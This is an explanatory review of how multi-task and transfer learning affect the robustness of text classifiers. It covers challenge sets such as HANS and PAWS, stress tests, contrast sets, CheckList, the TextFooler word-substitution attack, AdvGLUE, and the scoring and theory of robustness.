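# Multi-task learning, transfer learning and the robustness of text classifiers

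## Training on other tasks, and why it was expected to help

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Classifiers that score well on text resembling their training examples often do much worse when the text contains typing errors, comes from a new source, or doesn't follow a pattern that held throughout training. A robust classifier stays accurate under such changes.

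Developers commonly use data from beyond the target task in two ways. Transfer learning trains a model on other data first and then on the target task. Multi-task learning trains one model on several tasks at once. Both became popular mainly because they raised accuracy, and many researchers expected them to improve robustness too.

### The encoder and the output layer

Most classifiers in this literature have a large part and a small part. The large part, the encoder, is a neural network that turns a text into vectors (lists of numbers), one for each word or word fragment, and each vector depends on the words around it. The small part is the output layer, often a single matrix of weights $W$. It takes one vector $h(x)$ that stands for the whole text $x$ and computes a probability for each label $c$:

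$$P(c \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W^{\top} h(x)\big)_c$$

Softmax rescales the raw scores so that they are positive and sum to one.

The encoder is first pre-trained on large amounts of unlabelled text. BERT, a widely used encoder from 2018, learned by predicting masked words and predicting whether one sentence followed another. Fine-tuning then adds a new output layer and adjusts all the weights, including the encoder's, on labelled examples of the target task.

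Large language models that follow written instructions now compete with this approach. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025) found that such models often matched or beat fine-tuned BERT-like classifiers without any training on the task. They still judged the fine-tuned classifiers more practical for labelling text in bulk. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier comparisons that BERT-like models are still more stable and need less computing.

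### Tasks and training sets

Sentiment classification is the simplest of the tasks that recur in this research. The classifier takes one text as input and should label "a dull, overlong sequel", for example, as negative.

In natural language inference (NLI), a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). For the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy", the correct label is neutral, although one of the four people who checked the pair chose entailment. This pair comes from MNLI, a dataset introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017). Crowdworkers were shown a sentence and wrote three more, one that was definitely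 correct, one that might be correct, and one that was definitely incorrect. MNLI has about 393,000 training pairs. SNLI, an older dataset, has about 550,000, but all its premises are image captions, so the sentences are short and describe visible scenes.

In paraphrase identification, the classifier decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. The usual training set is QQP, which contains about 364,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora. For example, the pair "Bangkok vs Shanghai?" and "Shanghai vs Bangkok?" is labeled as a paraphrase.

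Stance detection is the task of deciding whether a comment favours or opposes a topic. For example, a classifier should label the comment "So much easier for parents!" as supporting the topic "School Day Should Be Extended", even though the comment never mentions school. Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *Stance Detection Benchmark*, collected ten stance datasets ranging from 2,394 to 75,385 examples, with two to four labels each.

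### Three training routes

Single-task learning means fine-tuning a classifier on one labelled dataset. Nearly every such classifier starts from a pre-trained encoder, so this baseline already includes some transfer, and most comparisons measure what another labelled task adds.

Intermediate fine-tuning adds a stage of training on another task before the target task. In *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018) started with a model pre-trained on unlabelled text, fine-tuned it on a large labelled task such as MNLI, and then fine-tuned it on the target task. On RTE, an NLI dataset with just 2,500 training examples, the MNLI stage raised BERT's accuracy from 70.0% to 83.4%. On a task about grammatical acceptability, the same stage lowered the score. They hoped the extra stage would make fine-tuning less brittle, and fewer training runs collapsed when they repeated them with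 different random starting weights. This shows greater stability across training runs, but it does not show how well the finished classifier performs on altered text.

Multi-task learning trains on all the datasets together. Each dataset $t$ has its own output layer $W_t$, and all of them sit on one encoder with weights $\theta$. For $T$ datasets with $n_t$ examples each, training minimises a weighted sum of the average losses:

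$$L(\theta, W_1, \dots, W_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lambda_t \, \frac{1}{n_t} \sum_{i=1}^{n_t} \ell\big(W_t^{\top} h_\theta(x_{t,i}),\, y_{t,i}\big)$$

Here $y_{t,i}$ is the correct label, and the loss $\ell$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave that label. The weight $\lambda_t$ sets how much dataset $t$ counts. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, set every $\lambda_t$ to 1 and saw no significant change when they varied the weights, perhaps because all their datasets were large.

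An output layer $W_t$ appears in only one term of the sum, so only its own dataset can change it. The encoder weights appear in every term, so their gradient, which determines how training changes them, is the sum of contributions from all the tasks. If MNLI pushes a weight up and QQP pushes it down, the encoder ends up with a compromise. This arrangement is still in use. *CMHL* (2026) describes a mental-health text classifier in which one output layer predicts the condition and another its severity, and both send gradients into a single encoder.

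Schiller and colleagues trained on their ten stance datasets in this way, and called it multi-dataset learning because all ten are versions of one task.

### How MT-DNN shares its parameters

Later robustness studies reuse the Multi-Task Deep Neural Network, or MT-DNN. In *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, Liu, He and colleagues (2019) trained it on the nine tasks of GLUE, a standard collection that includes MNLI, QQP, RTE and a sentiment dataset.

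The bottom layer converts each word fragment into a vector by adding vectors for the fragment itself, its position, and which of the two input sentences it belongs to. A stack of Transformer layers (the network design behind BERT) then adjusts each vector to reflect the surrounding fragments. All nine tasks share these layers, and each task has its own output module on top. The sentiment module is a single matrix, as in the formula above. For NLI and paraphrase pairs, the module goes over the two sentences several times and averages its predictions.

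Training starts from BERT's pre-trained weights. Each dataset is split into mini-batches of 32 examples, and the batches from all nine tasks are shuffled together. Each batch contains examples from one task and updates only the shared layers and that task's output module. Larger datasets produce more batches, so MNLI accounts for roughly 157 times as many updates as RTE, which amounts to making $\lambda_t$ proportional to $n_t$. Liu and colleagues usually then fine-tuned the model on each task in the ordinary way, so the full method is multi-task learning followed by transfer.

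The average GLUE score rose from 80.5 for BERT to 82.7 for MT-DNN, but pooling every available task may not be the best way to get such gains. *When to Use Multi-Task Learning vs Intermediate Fine-Tuning* (Weller, Seppi and Gardner, 2022) compared three methods on the same nine tasks with a smaller encoder. Training on all nine together averaged 73.3, against 75.8 for intermediate fine-tuning and 77.3 for multi-task learning with a single partner task. Of the two pairwise methods, multi-task learning usually did better when the target dataset was smaller than its partner, and intermediate fine-tuning when it was larger. This pattern held in 49 of the 53 pairings with a statistically significant difference. MT-DNN's larger encoder and final fine-tuning may explain why pooling looked better there. Both studies measured clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered test examples from the same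 source as the training data.

### Three kinds of failure

An adversarial edit is a change to the input meant to alter the prediction but not the correct label. In *Exploring and Improving Robustness of Multi Task Deep Neural Networks*, Murali (2020) swapped two neighbouring letters in an SNLI sentence, so that "A soccer game" became "A soccer gmae". People barely notice the swap, but it gives the encoder different word fragments and therefore different vectors. Edits can also replace whole words. Jin (2020) reported in *Transfer learning and robustness for natural language processing* that models with over 90% accuracy failed easily once synonyms had replaced about a tenth of the words. In their survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) point to evidence that a significant share of automatic edits do change the correct label or leave human readers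 disagreeing about it, so the label needs checking after each edit.

Testing a model on data from a different source involves no tampering with the examples. Williams and colleagues trained ESIM, then one of the best NLI models, on SNLI, and it classified 86.7% of SNLI's test pairs correctly. When they trained it on MNLI instead, it classified only 60.7% of the SNLI pairs correctly. But on MNLI's own test pairs, its accuracy was 72.3% for the genres it was trained on and 72.1% for five genres absent from the training set, such as fundraising letters and face-to-face conversation. Test data from a different source, or built in a different way, is called "out-of-distribution", so the term evidently covers both changes that greatly reduce accuracy and changes that barely affect it.

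The remaining kind of failure comes from shortcuts, also known as spurious correlations, which are prediction rules that work on most training examples but aren't part of the task. In MNLI, a hypothesis that reuses the premise's words usually follows from it. For example, "The doctor mentioned the manager who ran" entails "The doctor mentioned the manager". A classifier can therefore do well on MNLI by counting shared words, but this shortcut fails on HANS, a test set built to defeat it. In HANS, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not entail "The manager saw the tourists". PAWS tests the same shortcut in paraphrase detection, with pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

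The training data contain a few examples showing that word overlap does not guarantee entailment. Tu and colleagues counted 727 MNLI pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the label is not entailment. These minority examples make up fewer than one in 500 of the training pairs.

There is no strong reason to expect that fixing one of these failures would fix the others. A spelling corrector placed in front of the classifier would correct "gmae" but would not stop the classifier from relying on word counts. A shortcut can also still work on text from a new source. If word overlap goes with entailment in the new text too, a classifier that only counts words will pass the test and appear to understand the text. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) found a similar problem in question answering, where training sets and supposedly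 independent test sets largely share the same shortcuts.

Even within NLI, good results on one unfamiliar test set do not reliably predict good results on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on small samples of SNLI or MNLI and tracked their accuracy on seven other test sets. One model trained on SNLI reached 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%. After they subtracted the accuracy that clean accuracy alone would predict, results on two test sets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another.

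### Why researchers were hopeful

One argument for training on other tasks is that it broadens coverage. MNLI contains government reports and telephone calls, SNLI contains captions, and QQP contains questions. A classifier trained on all three is exposed to more vocabulary, more kinds of sentence, and perhaps more cases in which a shortcut fails. Whether this helps should depend on what the added data contain. Word overlap predicts entailment in MNLI and paraphrase in QQP, so combining the two, though a natural choice, could just as well strengthen the classifier's reliance on overlap.

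The idea that sharing parameters acts as regularisation (a restraint on fitting the quirks of one dataset) goes back at least to the 1990s. In *Multitask Learning*, Caruana (1997) argued that extra tasks make a network prefer solutions that explain more than one task. On simulated road images, a network also trained to predict features such as the position of the road's centre had 16% less steering error than the best network trained on steering alone. The advantage disappeared when Caruana randomly reassigned the extra labels among the images, so the benefit came from information in the extra tasks and not merely from having more outputs. This is good evidence, but it is harder to apply to text. Every road image had labels for all nine tasks, whereas an MNLI pair has only an NLI label. A shortcut that works on two datasets also explains more than one task, so the preference Caruana described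 could favour it.

Caruana also expected each task to need fewer examples of its own. If two tasks depend on the same feature of the input and their labels contain independent noise, a network can average over both sets of labels and learn the feature more reliably. MT-DNN seemed to support this. After fine-tuning on 549 SNLI examples, it reached 82.1% accuracy, while BERT reached 52.5%. However, MT-DNN had already trained on MNLI, which is the same task with different sentences, and the test pairs came from the same source as the 549 examples, so the result is better evidence of fast adaptation than of robustness. Tu and colleagues applied the same idea to shortcuts. They hypothesized that if multi-task learning reduces the number of examples needed to learn a pattern, a few hundred minority examples might be enough for a model to unlearn a shortcut.

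Liu and colleagues left MT-DNN's resistance to adversarial attacks for future work, and Schiller and colleagues took up the question within a year. When they started from MT-DNN's weights and trained on all ten stance datasets, their average score was 5.1 points higher than when they started from BERT and trained on each dataset separately. They then paraphrased the test sets, misspelled words in them and inserted irrelevant negations. By their measure, the models with the extra training were less robust than those trained on one dataset. They attributed this to the larger pool of training data, which they said had brought in more biases that the models then overfitted to.

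## How robustness is tested and scored

Before reaching their verdict on stance classifiers, Schiller and colleagues had to choose how to build the difficult test examples and which score to use, as in any robustness study. A different choice of either can reverse the ranking of the same two classifiers.

The survey by Wang and colleagues gives a definition that covers most of this work. A classifier $f$ learns from examples drawn from a distribution $D$. The tester then draws a text $x'$ and its correct label $y'$ from a different distribution $D'$. Robust accuracy is the probability that the classifier gets such an example right:

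$$\text{robust accuracy} = P_{(x',\,y') \sim D'}\big[f(x') = y'\big]$$

The definition leaves $D'$ open, so a classifier has as many robust accuracies as there are ways to build a test.

### Challenge sets for word overlap

A challenge set is a fixed test set on which a known shortcut fails. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS around three versions of the word-overlap shortcut in NLI:

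| Shortcut | Rule | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

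For each shortcut, they wrote five sentence templates on which the rule gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. One template on which the subsequence rule fails pairs "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" with "The [noun 2] [verb]", producing "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose vocabulary that made every sentence plausible, because otherwise a classifier could reject a hypothesis such as "The book read the student" without looking at the premise.

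HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because neutral and contradiction are hard to tell apart in its sentences. If an MNLI-trained classifier answers neutral or contradiction, the tester counts the answer as non-entailment.

McCoy and colleagues tested BERT and three older models on HANS. All four were almost always right when the correct label was entailment, but mostly scored below 10% when it was non-entailment, where guessing would give 50%. Averaging the two halves gives a score close to 50%, which looks like guessing even though the models were consistently following a rule, so HANS results need to be split by label. Crowdworkers also found HANS hard, with 76% accuracy, but they did about equally well on both labels, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the models' lopsided errors.

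*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), the counterpart for paraphrase identification, starts from real sentences. A program tags each word with its part of speech, marks the names of people and places, and refills the pattern with the same words in a new order. "Flights from New York to Florida" can become "Flights from Florida to New York". The program keeps a new sentence only if a language model assigns it nearly as high a probability as the original, and only about 3% of candidates passed. People then repaired or rejected clumsy sentences, and five raters judged whether each remaining pair was a paraphrase. The final set includes only pairs on which at least four raters agreed. Since swapping words usually changes the meaning, Zhang and colleagues also translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back, which usually preserves it.

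BERT trained on QQP scored 90.5% on QQP and 33.5% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those pairs are paraphrases, so a classifier would score about 31% by calling every pair a paraphrase and about 69% by never doing so. BERT's score is close to what a classifier would get by relying only on word overlap.

A low score on either set could mean that the encoder cannot represent word order, or that the training data did not require it to use word order. Retraining helps distinguish these explanations. When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data, BERT rose to 85.0% on PAWS and stayed at 90.5% on QQP, while a model that ignores word order almost entirely rose only from 29.0% to 30.0% on PAWS. McCoy and colleagues got very good HANS scores from BERT after adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI. BERT's low scores were therefore mostly due to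 its training data.

But a model can score high after such training by learning a new shortcut. In another run, McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the added data, including passive premises that entail the hypothesis. BERT then got 0% on those passives. It had seen many passive premises labeled non-entailment and had probably learned that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis.

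### Stress tests

A stress test makes one controlled change to ordinary examples. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) first read the mistakes that the best sentence-encoding model made on MNLI. In one sample of 100 errors, they attributed 29 to misleading word overlap and 13 to words such as "not". They then generated similar cases automatically.

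The distraction tests add a phrase that is always true. Adding it doesn't change when the sentence is true, so the correct label stays the same. The word-overlap test appends "and true is true" to the hypothesis, the negation test appends "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, and the length test appends "and true is true" five times to the premise. The noise test misspells one word, either by swapping two neighbouring letters ("teh" for "the") or by replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard.

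Naik and colleagues also included competence tests, which use new pairs that require a particular kind of reasoning. One test replaces a word with its opposite, so that "I love the Cinderella story" contradicts "I hate the Cinderella story", and another alters quantities.

The model whose errors the researchers had studied scored 74.2% on ordinary MNLI pairs, 51.1% with misspellings, 39.5% with the negation phrase and 15.1% on opposites. Random guessing would score 33%. Another model, which also processed words letter by letter, scored 73.7% on ordinary pairs and 68.3% with misspellings, but only 11.6% on opposites. Averaging these results into one robustness score would hide the most useful information, which is how much each model's accuracy varies with the type of test.

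Models can fail a stress test for a reason other than the one it is named for. If "not" had misled the models in the negation test, they should have predicted contradiction more often, but Naik and colleagues found more wrong predictions of neutral. The added phrase also contains "false", "is" and "true", which reduce the proportion of words the two sentences share, and this apparently mattered more than the negation. The word-overlap stress test also reduces this proportion, whereas HANS makes the overlap complete, so a classifier could pass one of these tests and fail the other.

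Training on the change being tested weakens a stress test in the same way it weakens HANS. One simple model rose from 51.4% to 68.9% on the negation test after training on examples with the phrase used in the test. When Naik and colleagues replaced the phrase with "green is not red", the model scored 49.0%.

### Contrast sets

Stress tests such as the misspellings don't change the correct label, so a robust classifier's prediction shouldn't change either. To make a contrast set, an expert makes small edits that usually do change the correct label. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) built contrast sets for ten datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, mostly with people who had helped create the original datasets.

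One of the ten is a stance dataset. In the original example, the claim is "Should uniforms be worn at school", and the comment opposes it, arguing that uniforms emphasise the social divisions they are meant to remove. The editor changed "worn" to "banned" and left the argument essentially unchanged, so the comment now supports the claim. A classifier that uses only the comment will give the same answer both times and get one of them wrong.

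Gardner and colleagues scored models by contrast consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the model classifies the original and every edited version correctly. On film reviews from IMDb, BERT got 93.8% of the originals and 84.2% of the edited versions right, and it got both right 77.8% of the time. People scored 94.3% on a sample of the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions, so the edits hadn't made the task harder for them. Consistency tends to fall as a set grows, even if accuracy on each example stays the same, because a single mistake makes the whole set count as wrong. This makes comparisons between datasets unreliable when one has a single edit per example and another has several.

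A failure shows that the model's boundary between labels is wrong near that example. A pass is weaker evidence, because the expert tries only a few of the many possible edits. Gardner and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and noted that ordinary test sets and adversarial attacks share it. They also recommended making the edits without looking at a model's predictions, because examples chosen because one model fails on them may reflect that model's peculiarities.

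### CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method adapted from software engineering, where testers check how a program behaves on small cases without looking at its code. CheckList is a grid in which each row is an ability the task requires, such as handling negation, names or typing errors, and each column is a type of test.

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known labels. For example, a template combining a negation, a positive verb and a noun yields "I didn't love the food" and many sentences like it. In late 2019, Google's commercial sentiment classifier got 76.4% of these wrong.

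An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the prediction and counts how often the prediction changes anyway. When Ribeiro and colleagues replaced place names in tweets about airlines, the Google classifier failed 20.8% of the time.

A directional expectation test changes the input in a way whose effect the tester can predict. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive. In such tests, the Google classifier's sentiment score rose by more than the permitted 0.1 in 34.6% of cases.

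Invariance and directional tests compare a classifier's predictions before and after a change to the input, so they work on unlabelled text. But a classifier that labels every text positive would pass every invariance test, so minimum functionality tests are needed to catch it.

A single classifier can have very different failure rates across the grid. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with an improved pre-training procedure, reached 94.8% clean accuracy after fine-tuning on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences. It failed only 3.8% of the invariance tests that swapped two neighbouring characters, so someone who tested only typing errors would have judged it robust. But it failed 30.2% of the tests on sentences such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great".

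Some failures in the grid are weaker evidence against a model than others. RoBERTa also misclassified 81.8% of short neutral sentences, such as "That is a private aircraft", but SST-2 has only positive and negative labels. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds, and training without neutral examples does little to teach a classifier to produce such values.

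### Training on one source and testing on another

A tester can also use an existing dataset for the same task, as Williams and colleagues did with SNLI. Nobody designed its examples to cause errors, so the result is probably closer to how a classifier performs in practice on text from a new source. However, the cause of any failure is harder to find, because vocabulary, sentence length, the mix of labels and the instructions to annotators may all differ at once.

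In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) proposed treating such a pair of datasets as no longer informative once at least one fine-tuned model scores above 90% on its own test set and loses no more than 3 points on the new one. The 3-point margin allows for random variation between training runs. They did not judge pairs where a model does about equally well on both sets but scores below 90%, because a gap could still appear as models improve on the original data.

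They also warned against treating a challenge set as equivalent to an ordinary change of source. In their survey, Wang and colleagues gave a related warning from image recognition, where robustness to artificial changes sometimes brought little or no robustness to natural ones.

### How TextFooler attacks a classifier

All the tests so far use examples prepared in advance, whereas an automated attack searches for new ones while querying the classifier. The standard attack of this kind is TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019). It submits texts to the classifier and uses the predicted label and the score for each label, without access to the classifier's weights or training data.

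Let $X$ be a text that the classifier correctly labels $Y$, and let $F_Y(X)$ be the classifier's score for that label. The attack runs as follows.

1. It deletes each word $w$ in turn and measures how far the score for the correct label falls:

$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

If the deletion also changes the predicted label, the attack adds the rise in the new label's score to $I_w$. It then ranks the words by $I_w$ and drops function words such as "the" and "when".

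2. For the highest-ranked word, it looks up as many as 50 near-synonyms. These are words whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least about 0.7 with the vector of the original word. It keeps those with the same part of speech.

3. It puts each candidate into the text. A separate model turns the old and new texts into vectors, and the attack discards the candidate if the similarity between them is below a threshold.

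4. It submits the surviving versions to the classifier. If any of them changes the predicted label, the attack picks the one most similar to the original text and stops.

5. If none does, it keeps the replacement that lowers the score for $Y$ the most, provided one lowers it at all, and returns to step 2 with the next word. If it runs out of words, the attack has failed.

In one experiment, TextFooler altered a film review that read "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality". It replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and the label from the classifier it was attacking changed from negative to positive.

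On short film reviews, the attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by replacing about a sixth of the words. On SNLI, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 4.0%. Much of the drop comes from the ranking in step 1. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same proportion of words but chose them at random, BERT still classified 68.3% of the film reviews correctly. Accuracy under attack is therefore close to the worst case, and 11.5% would be a poor forecast for text whose writers happened to use other words. Edits that change the correct label also inflate an attack's success rate. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues found that success rates fell by more than 70 percentage points under stricter checks on meaning and grammar.

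### Attacks fitted to one model and fixed adversarial sets

TextFooler chooses its edits based on one classifier's outputs, and many of the altered texts fool only that classifier. Jin and colleagues found that BERT correctly classified 87.9% of the altered IMDb reviews that had fooled an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads words in sequence, and 59.3% of the altered SNLI pairs that had fooled ESIM. Using adversarial examples built against one classifier to compare it with another therefore gives the second a large advantage.

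Running the attack afresh on each classifier avoids this problem, but the result then depends on how many queries the attack may make. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) points out that a classifier looks more robust when this limit is lower, and that the field had no established protocol for setting it. The limit matters more for long texts. Against BERT, TextFooler averaged 166 queries per short film review and 1,134 per full-length IMDb review.

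The alternative is to test every classifier on the same fixed set of examples, such as AdvGLUE. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applied 14 attack methods to five GLUE tasks, including sentiment, paraphrase identification and NLI. One method was TextFooler, and others paraphrased sentences, added distracting web addresses or drew on examples written by people. The automated word-level attacks targeted BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. The researchers kept an example from these attacks only if all three misclassified it and no more than 15% of its words had changed. Five people then labelled the candidates, and at least four of them agreed on the original label for only about a tenth of the generated examples. The finished test set has 4,978 examples.

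ELECTRA, a strong encoder that wasn't among the three targets, averaged 93.16 on GLUE and 41.69 on AdvGLUE. This is good evidence that different encoders share weaknesses. The AdvGLUE score doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed against ELECTRA, because the filtering removed most of the edits that failed against other models. The choice of targets also affects comparisons between training methods. A multi-task model could beat ordinary BERT on AdvGLUE partly because many of the examples were selected because they fooled BERT.

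### The scores and how they are related

Suppose a tester attacks $N$ examples. The attack skips those that the classifier already gets wrong. Among the rest it succeeds on $N_{\text{succ}}$ and fails on $N_{\text{fail}}$. With the definitions in *SemRoDe* (2024), a paper on training classifiers to resist word substitutions, clean accuracy $a$, accuracy under attack $r$ and attack success rate $s$ are:

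$$a = \frac{N_{\text{succ}} + N_{\text{fail}}}{N}, \qquad r = \frac{N_{\text{fail}}}{N}, \qquad s = \frac{N_{\text{succ}}}{N_{\text{succ}} + N_{\text{fail}}}$$

Accuracy under attack is robust accuracy for the case where $D'$ consists of attacked texts. Two further scores compare it with clean accuracy. The gap is $a - r$, in percentage points, and the relative drop is $(a - r)/a$. Since $N_{\text{succ}} = (a - r)N$ and $N_{\text{succ}} + N_{\text{fail}} = aN$, the attack success rate is

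$$s = \frac{a - r}{a} = 1 - \frac{r}{a}$$

so it equals the relative drop. Published figures bear this out. TextFooler reduced the LSTM's accuracy on IMDb from 89.8% to 0.3%, and $1 - 0.3/89.8$ is 99.7%, which is the success rate that Jin and colleagues reported.

The formula is exact only if both accuracies are measured on the same examples. For instance, *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) measures clean accuracy on the whole test set but the attack scores on 1,000 randomly chosen examples, so the formula is only approximate there.

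The relative drop in accuracy can understate the share of correct answers lost when the tester applies a change, such as typing errors, to every example, because some wrong answers become right by luck. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 texts right, and typing errors spoil 10 of those answers but correct 4 others. Accuracy falls to 74%, a relative drop of 7.5%, although 12.5% of the correct answers were lost. HANS examples have no unaltered versions, so the gap between accuracy on MNLI and on HANS reflects both the effect of the shortcut being tested and any other differences between the two sets.

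The names of scores also vary between papers. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* defines "adversarial accuracy" as 100 minus the attack success rate. This is higher than accuracy under attack for any classifier that makes mistakes on clean text, unless the attack always succeeds. Some studies use other scores, such as the resilience score on which Schiller and colleagues based their conclusion.

### When the scores disagree

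Consider two classifiers facing the same attack on the same texts:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Accuracy under attack | 60% | 56% |
| Gap | 20 points | 14 points |
| Attack success rate (relative drop) | 25% | 20% |

If an attack on 100 texts reduces classifier A's correct answers from 80 to 60 and classifier B's from 70 to 56, A still classifies more texts correctly under attack, but B loses a smaller share of its correct answers (20% compared with 25%).

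Accuracy under attack, the share of all texts classified correctly after the attack, is the right measure for choosing a classifier for texts that attackers have altered, and it favors A. The attack success rate measures something narrower, how easily an attacker can overturn a correct answer, and by this measure B is more robust. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) counts only correctly classified examples to keep differences in clean accuracy out of the comparison. The gap gives the number of additional errors per 100 texts, which matters to someone who has to correct them by hand.

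A low attack success rate by itself is little evidence of a good classifier. If a classifier labels every review positive, the attack success rate is zero because no edit can change the label, but the classifier is right only half the time on a balanced test set.

Accuracy under attack can rise just because clean accuracy does, which is a particular problem for transfer and multi-task learning because both often raise clean accuracy. Suppose multi-task training raises a classifier's clean accuracy from 80% to 84%, and the attack still turns a quarter of its correct answers into wrong ones. Accuracy under attack rises from 60% to 63%, the gap between the two accuracies widens from 20 to 21 points, and the attack success rate stays at 25%. Depending on the score, a paper could report that multi-task learning improved robustness, harmed it or made no difference. Readers can calculate all three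 scores if the paper gives both accuracies.

The two accuracies also show whether a loss on clean text is worth accepting. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that any loss of clean accuracy may be too much where attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack do little harm. If attackers alter a share $q$ of the texts, overall accuracy is $(1 - q)a + qr$. Model A beats B at every $q$. If all errors are equally harmful, A is better than a third classifier with 76% clean accuracy and 66% under attack only while attackers alter fewer than 40% of the texts.

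## What theory predicts

Mathematical arguments suggest that multi-task and transfer learning can either help or harm a classifier. Sharing an encoder can reduce the number of examples each task needs, and an attacker may find it harder to damage several predictions at once. But a shared encoder can lead a classifier to use features that matter only to another task, and fine-tuning can damage good pre-trained features. Each argument depends on assumptions, some of which fit text poorly.

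### Dividing the cost of an encoder

Caruana expected each task to need fewer examples of its own when several tasks are learned together. Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, gave this idea a precise form. Baxter assumed that tasks come from an "environment", a probability distribution over related tasks, and that the learner looks for one set of features that works for all of them. With $T$ tasks, the number of examples needed per task grows at most in proportion to

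$$a + \frac{b}{T}$$

Here $a$ is the number of examples a task would need if the right features were already known, and $b$ measures how wide the choice of features is. Suppose $a$ is 100 and $b$ is 10,000. Ignoring constant factors, a task learned alone needs 10,100 examples, while each of 100 tasks learned together needs 200.

Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, analysed a shared function with a separate predictor for each task, which matches the encoder and output layers of a text classifier. Their result limits the excess risk. This is the amount by which the average loss on new examples exceeds the lowest average loss that any encoder and output layers of the chosen kind could reach. For $T$ tasks with $n$ examples each, and for many common kinds of encoder, the bound has the form

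$$\text{excess risk} \le \frac{C_1}{\sqrt{nT}} + \frac{C_2}{\sqrt{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{nT}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ don't depend on $n$ or $T$. The first term is the cost of learning the encoder, and it shrinks with every added task because all $nT$ examples contribute to it. The second is the cost of learning the output layers. Each of those learns only from its own $n$ examples, so adding tasks doesn't help.

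The benefit can be large. In one of their examples, the inputs are points spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and each task is to decide which side of a plane through the centre a point lies on. The directions perpendicular to these planes all lie in the same unknown $K$-dimensional subspace. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $n = 100$ examples per task, their formula implies that any method that learns one task alone, and whose result doesn't depend on the choice of coordinate axes, will misclassify at least 31% of points with 95% probability. As the number of tasks grows, the error bound for shared learning approaches a value that depends only on $K/n$ and not on $d$.

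Maurer and colleagues conclude that multi-task learning isn't worth the extra computation if the inputs have only about $K$ dimensions. Text classifiers may be closer to this case than the sphere example suggests, because a pre-trained encoder has already found many of the useful features.

The bound also compares the learned encoder with the best shared encoder, which may be poor if the tasks need conflicting features. *Learning from Similar Linear Representations* (2025) addresses this problem for linear models. Its methods do better than single-task learning when the tasks' representations are similar enough and few tasks are outliers, and at least as well when the representations are dissimilar. This result shows robustness to badly chosen tasks but doesn't directly address robustness to altered inputs.

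### Rare patterns and absent ones

These bounds concern average loss on new examples from the same sources as the training data, so they guarantee very little about minority examples. Tu and colleagues counted 727 of these in MNLI, about 0.2% of the dataset. A classifier could get every such pair wrong and lose only 0.2 points of clean accuracy.

The mechanism behind the bounds is more encouraging. If training on QQP has led the encoder to represent word order, MNLI's output layer requires only enough examples to learn how word order affects entailment. A few hundred might suffice, as Tu and colleagues hypothesised.

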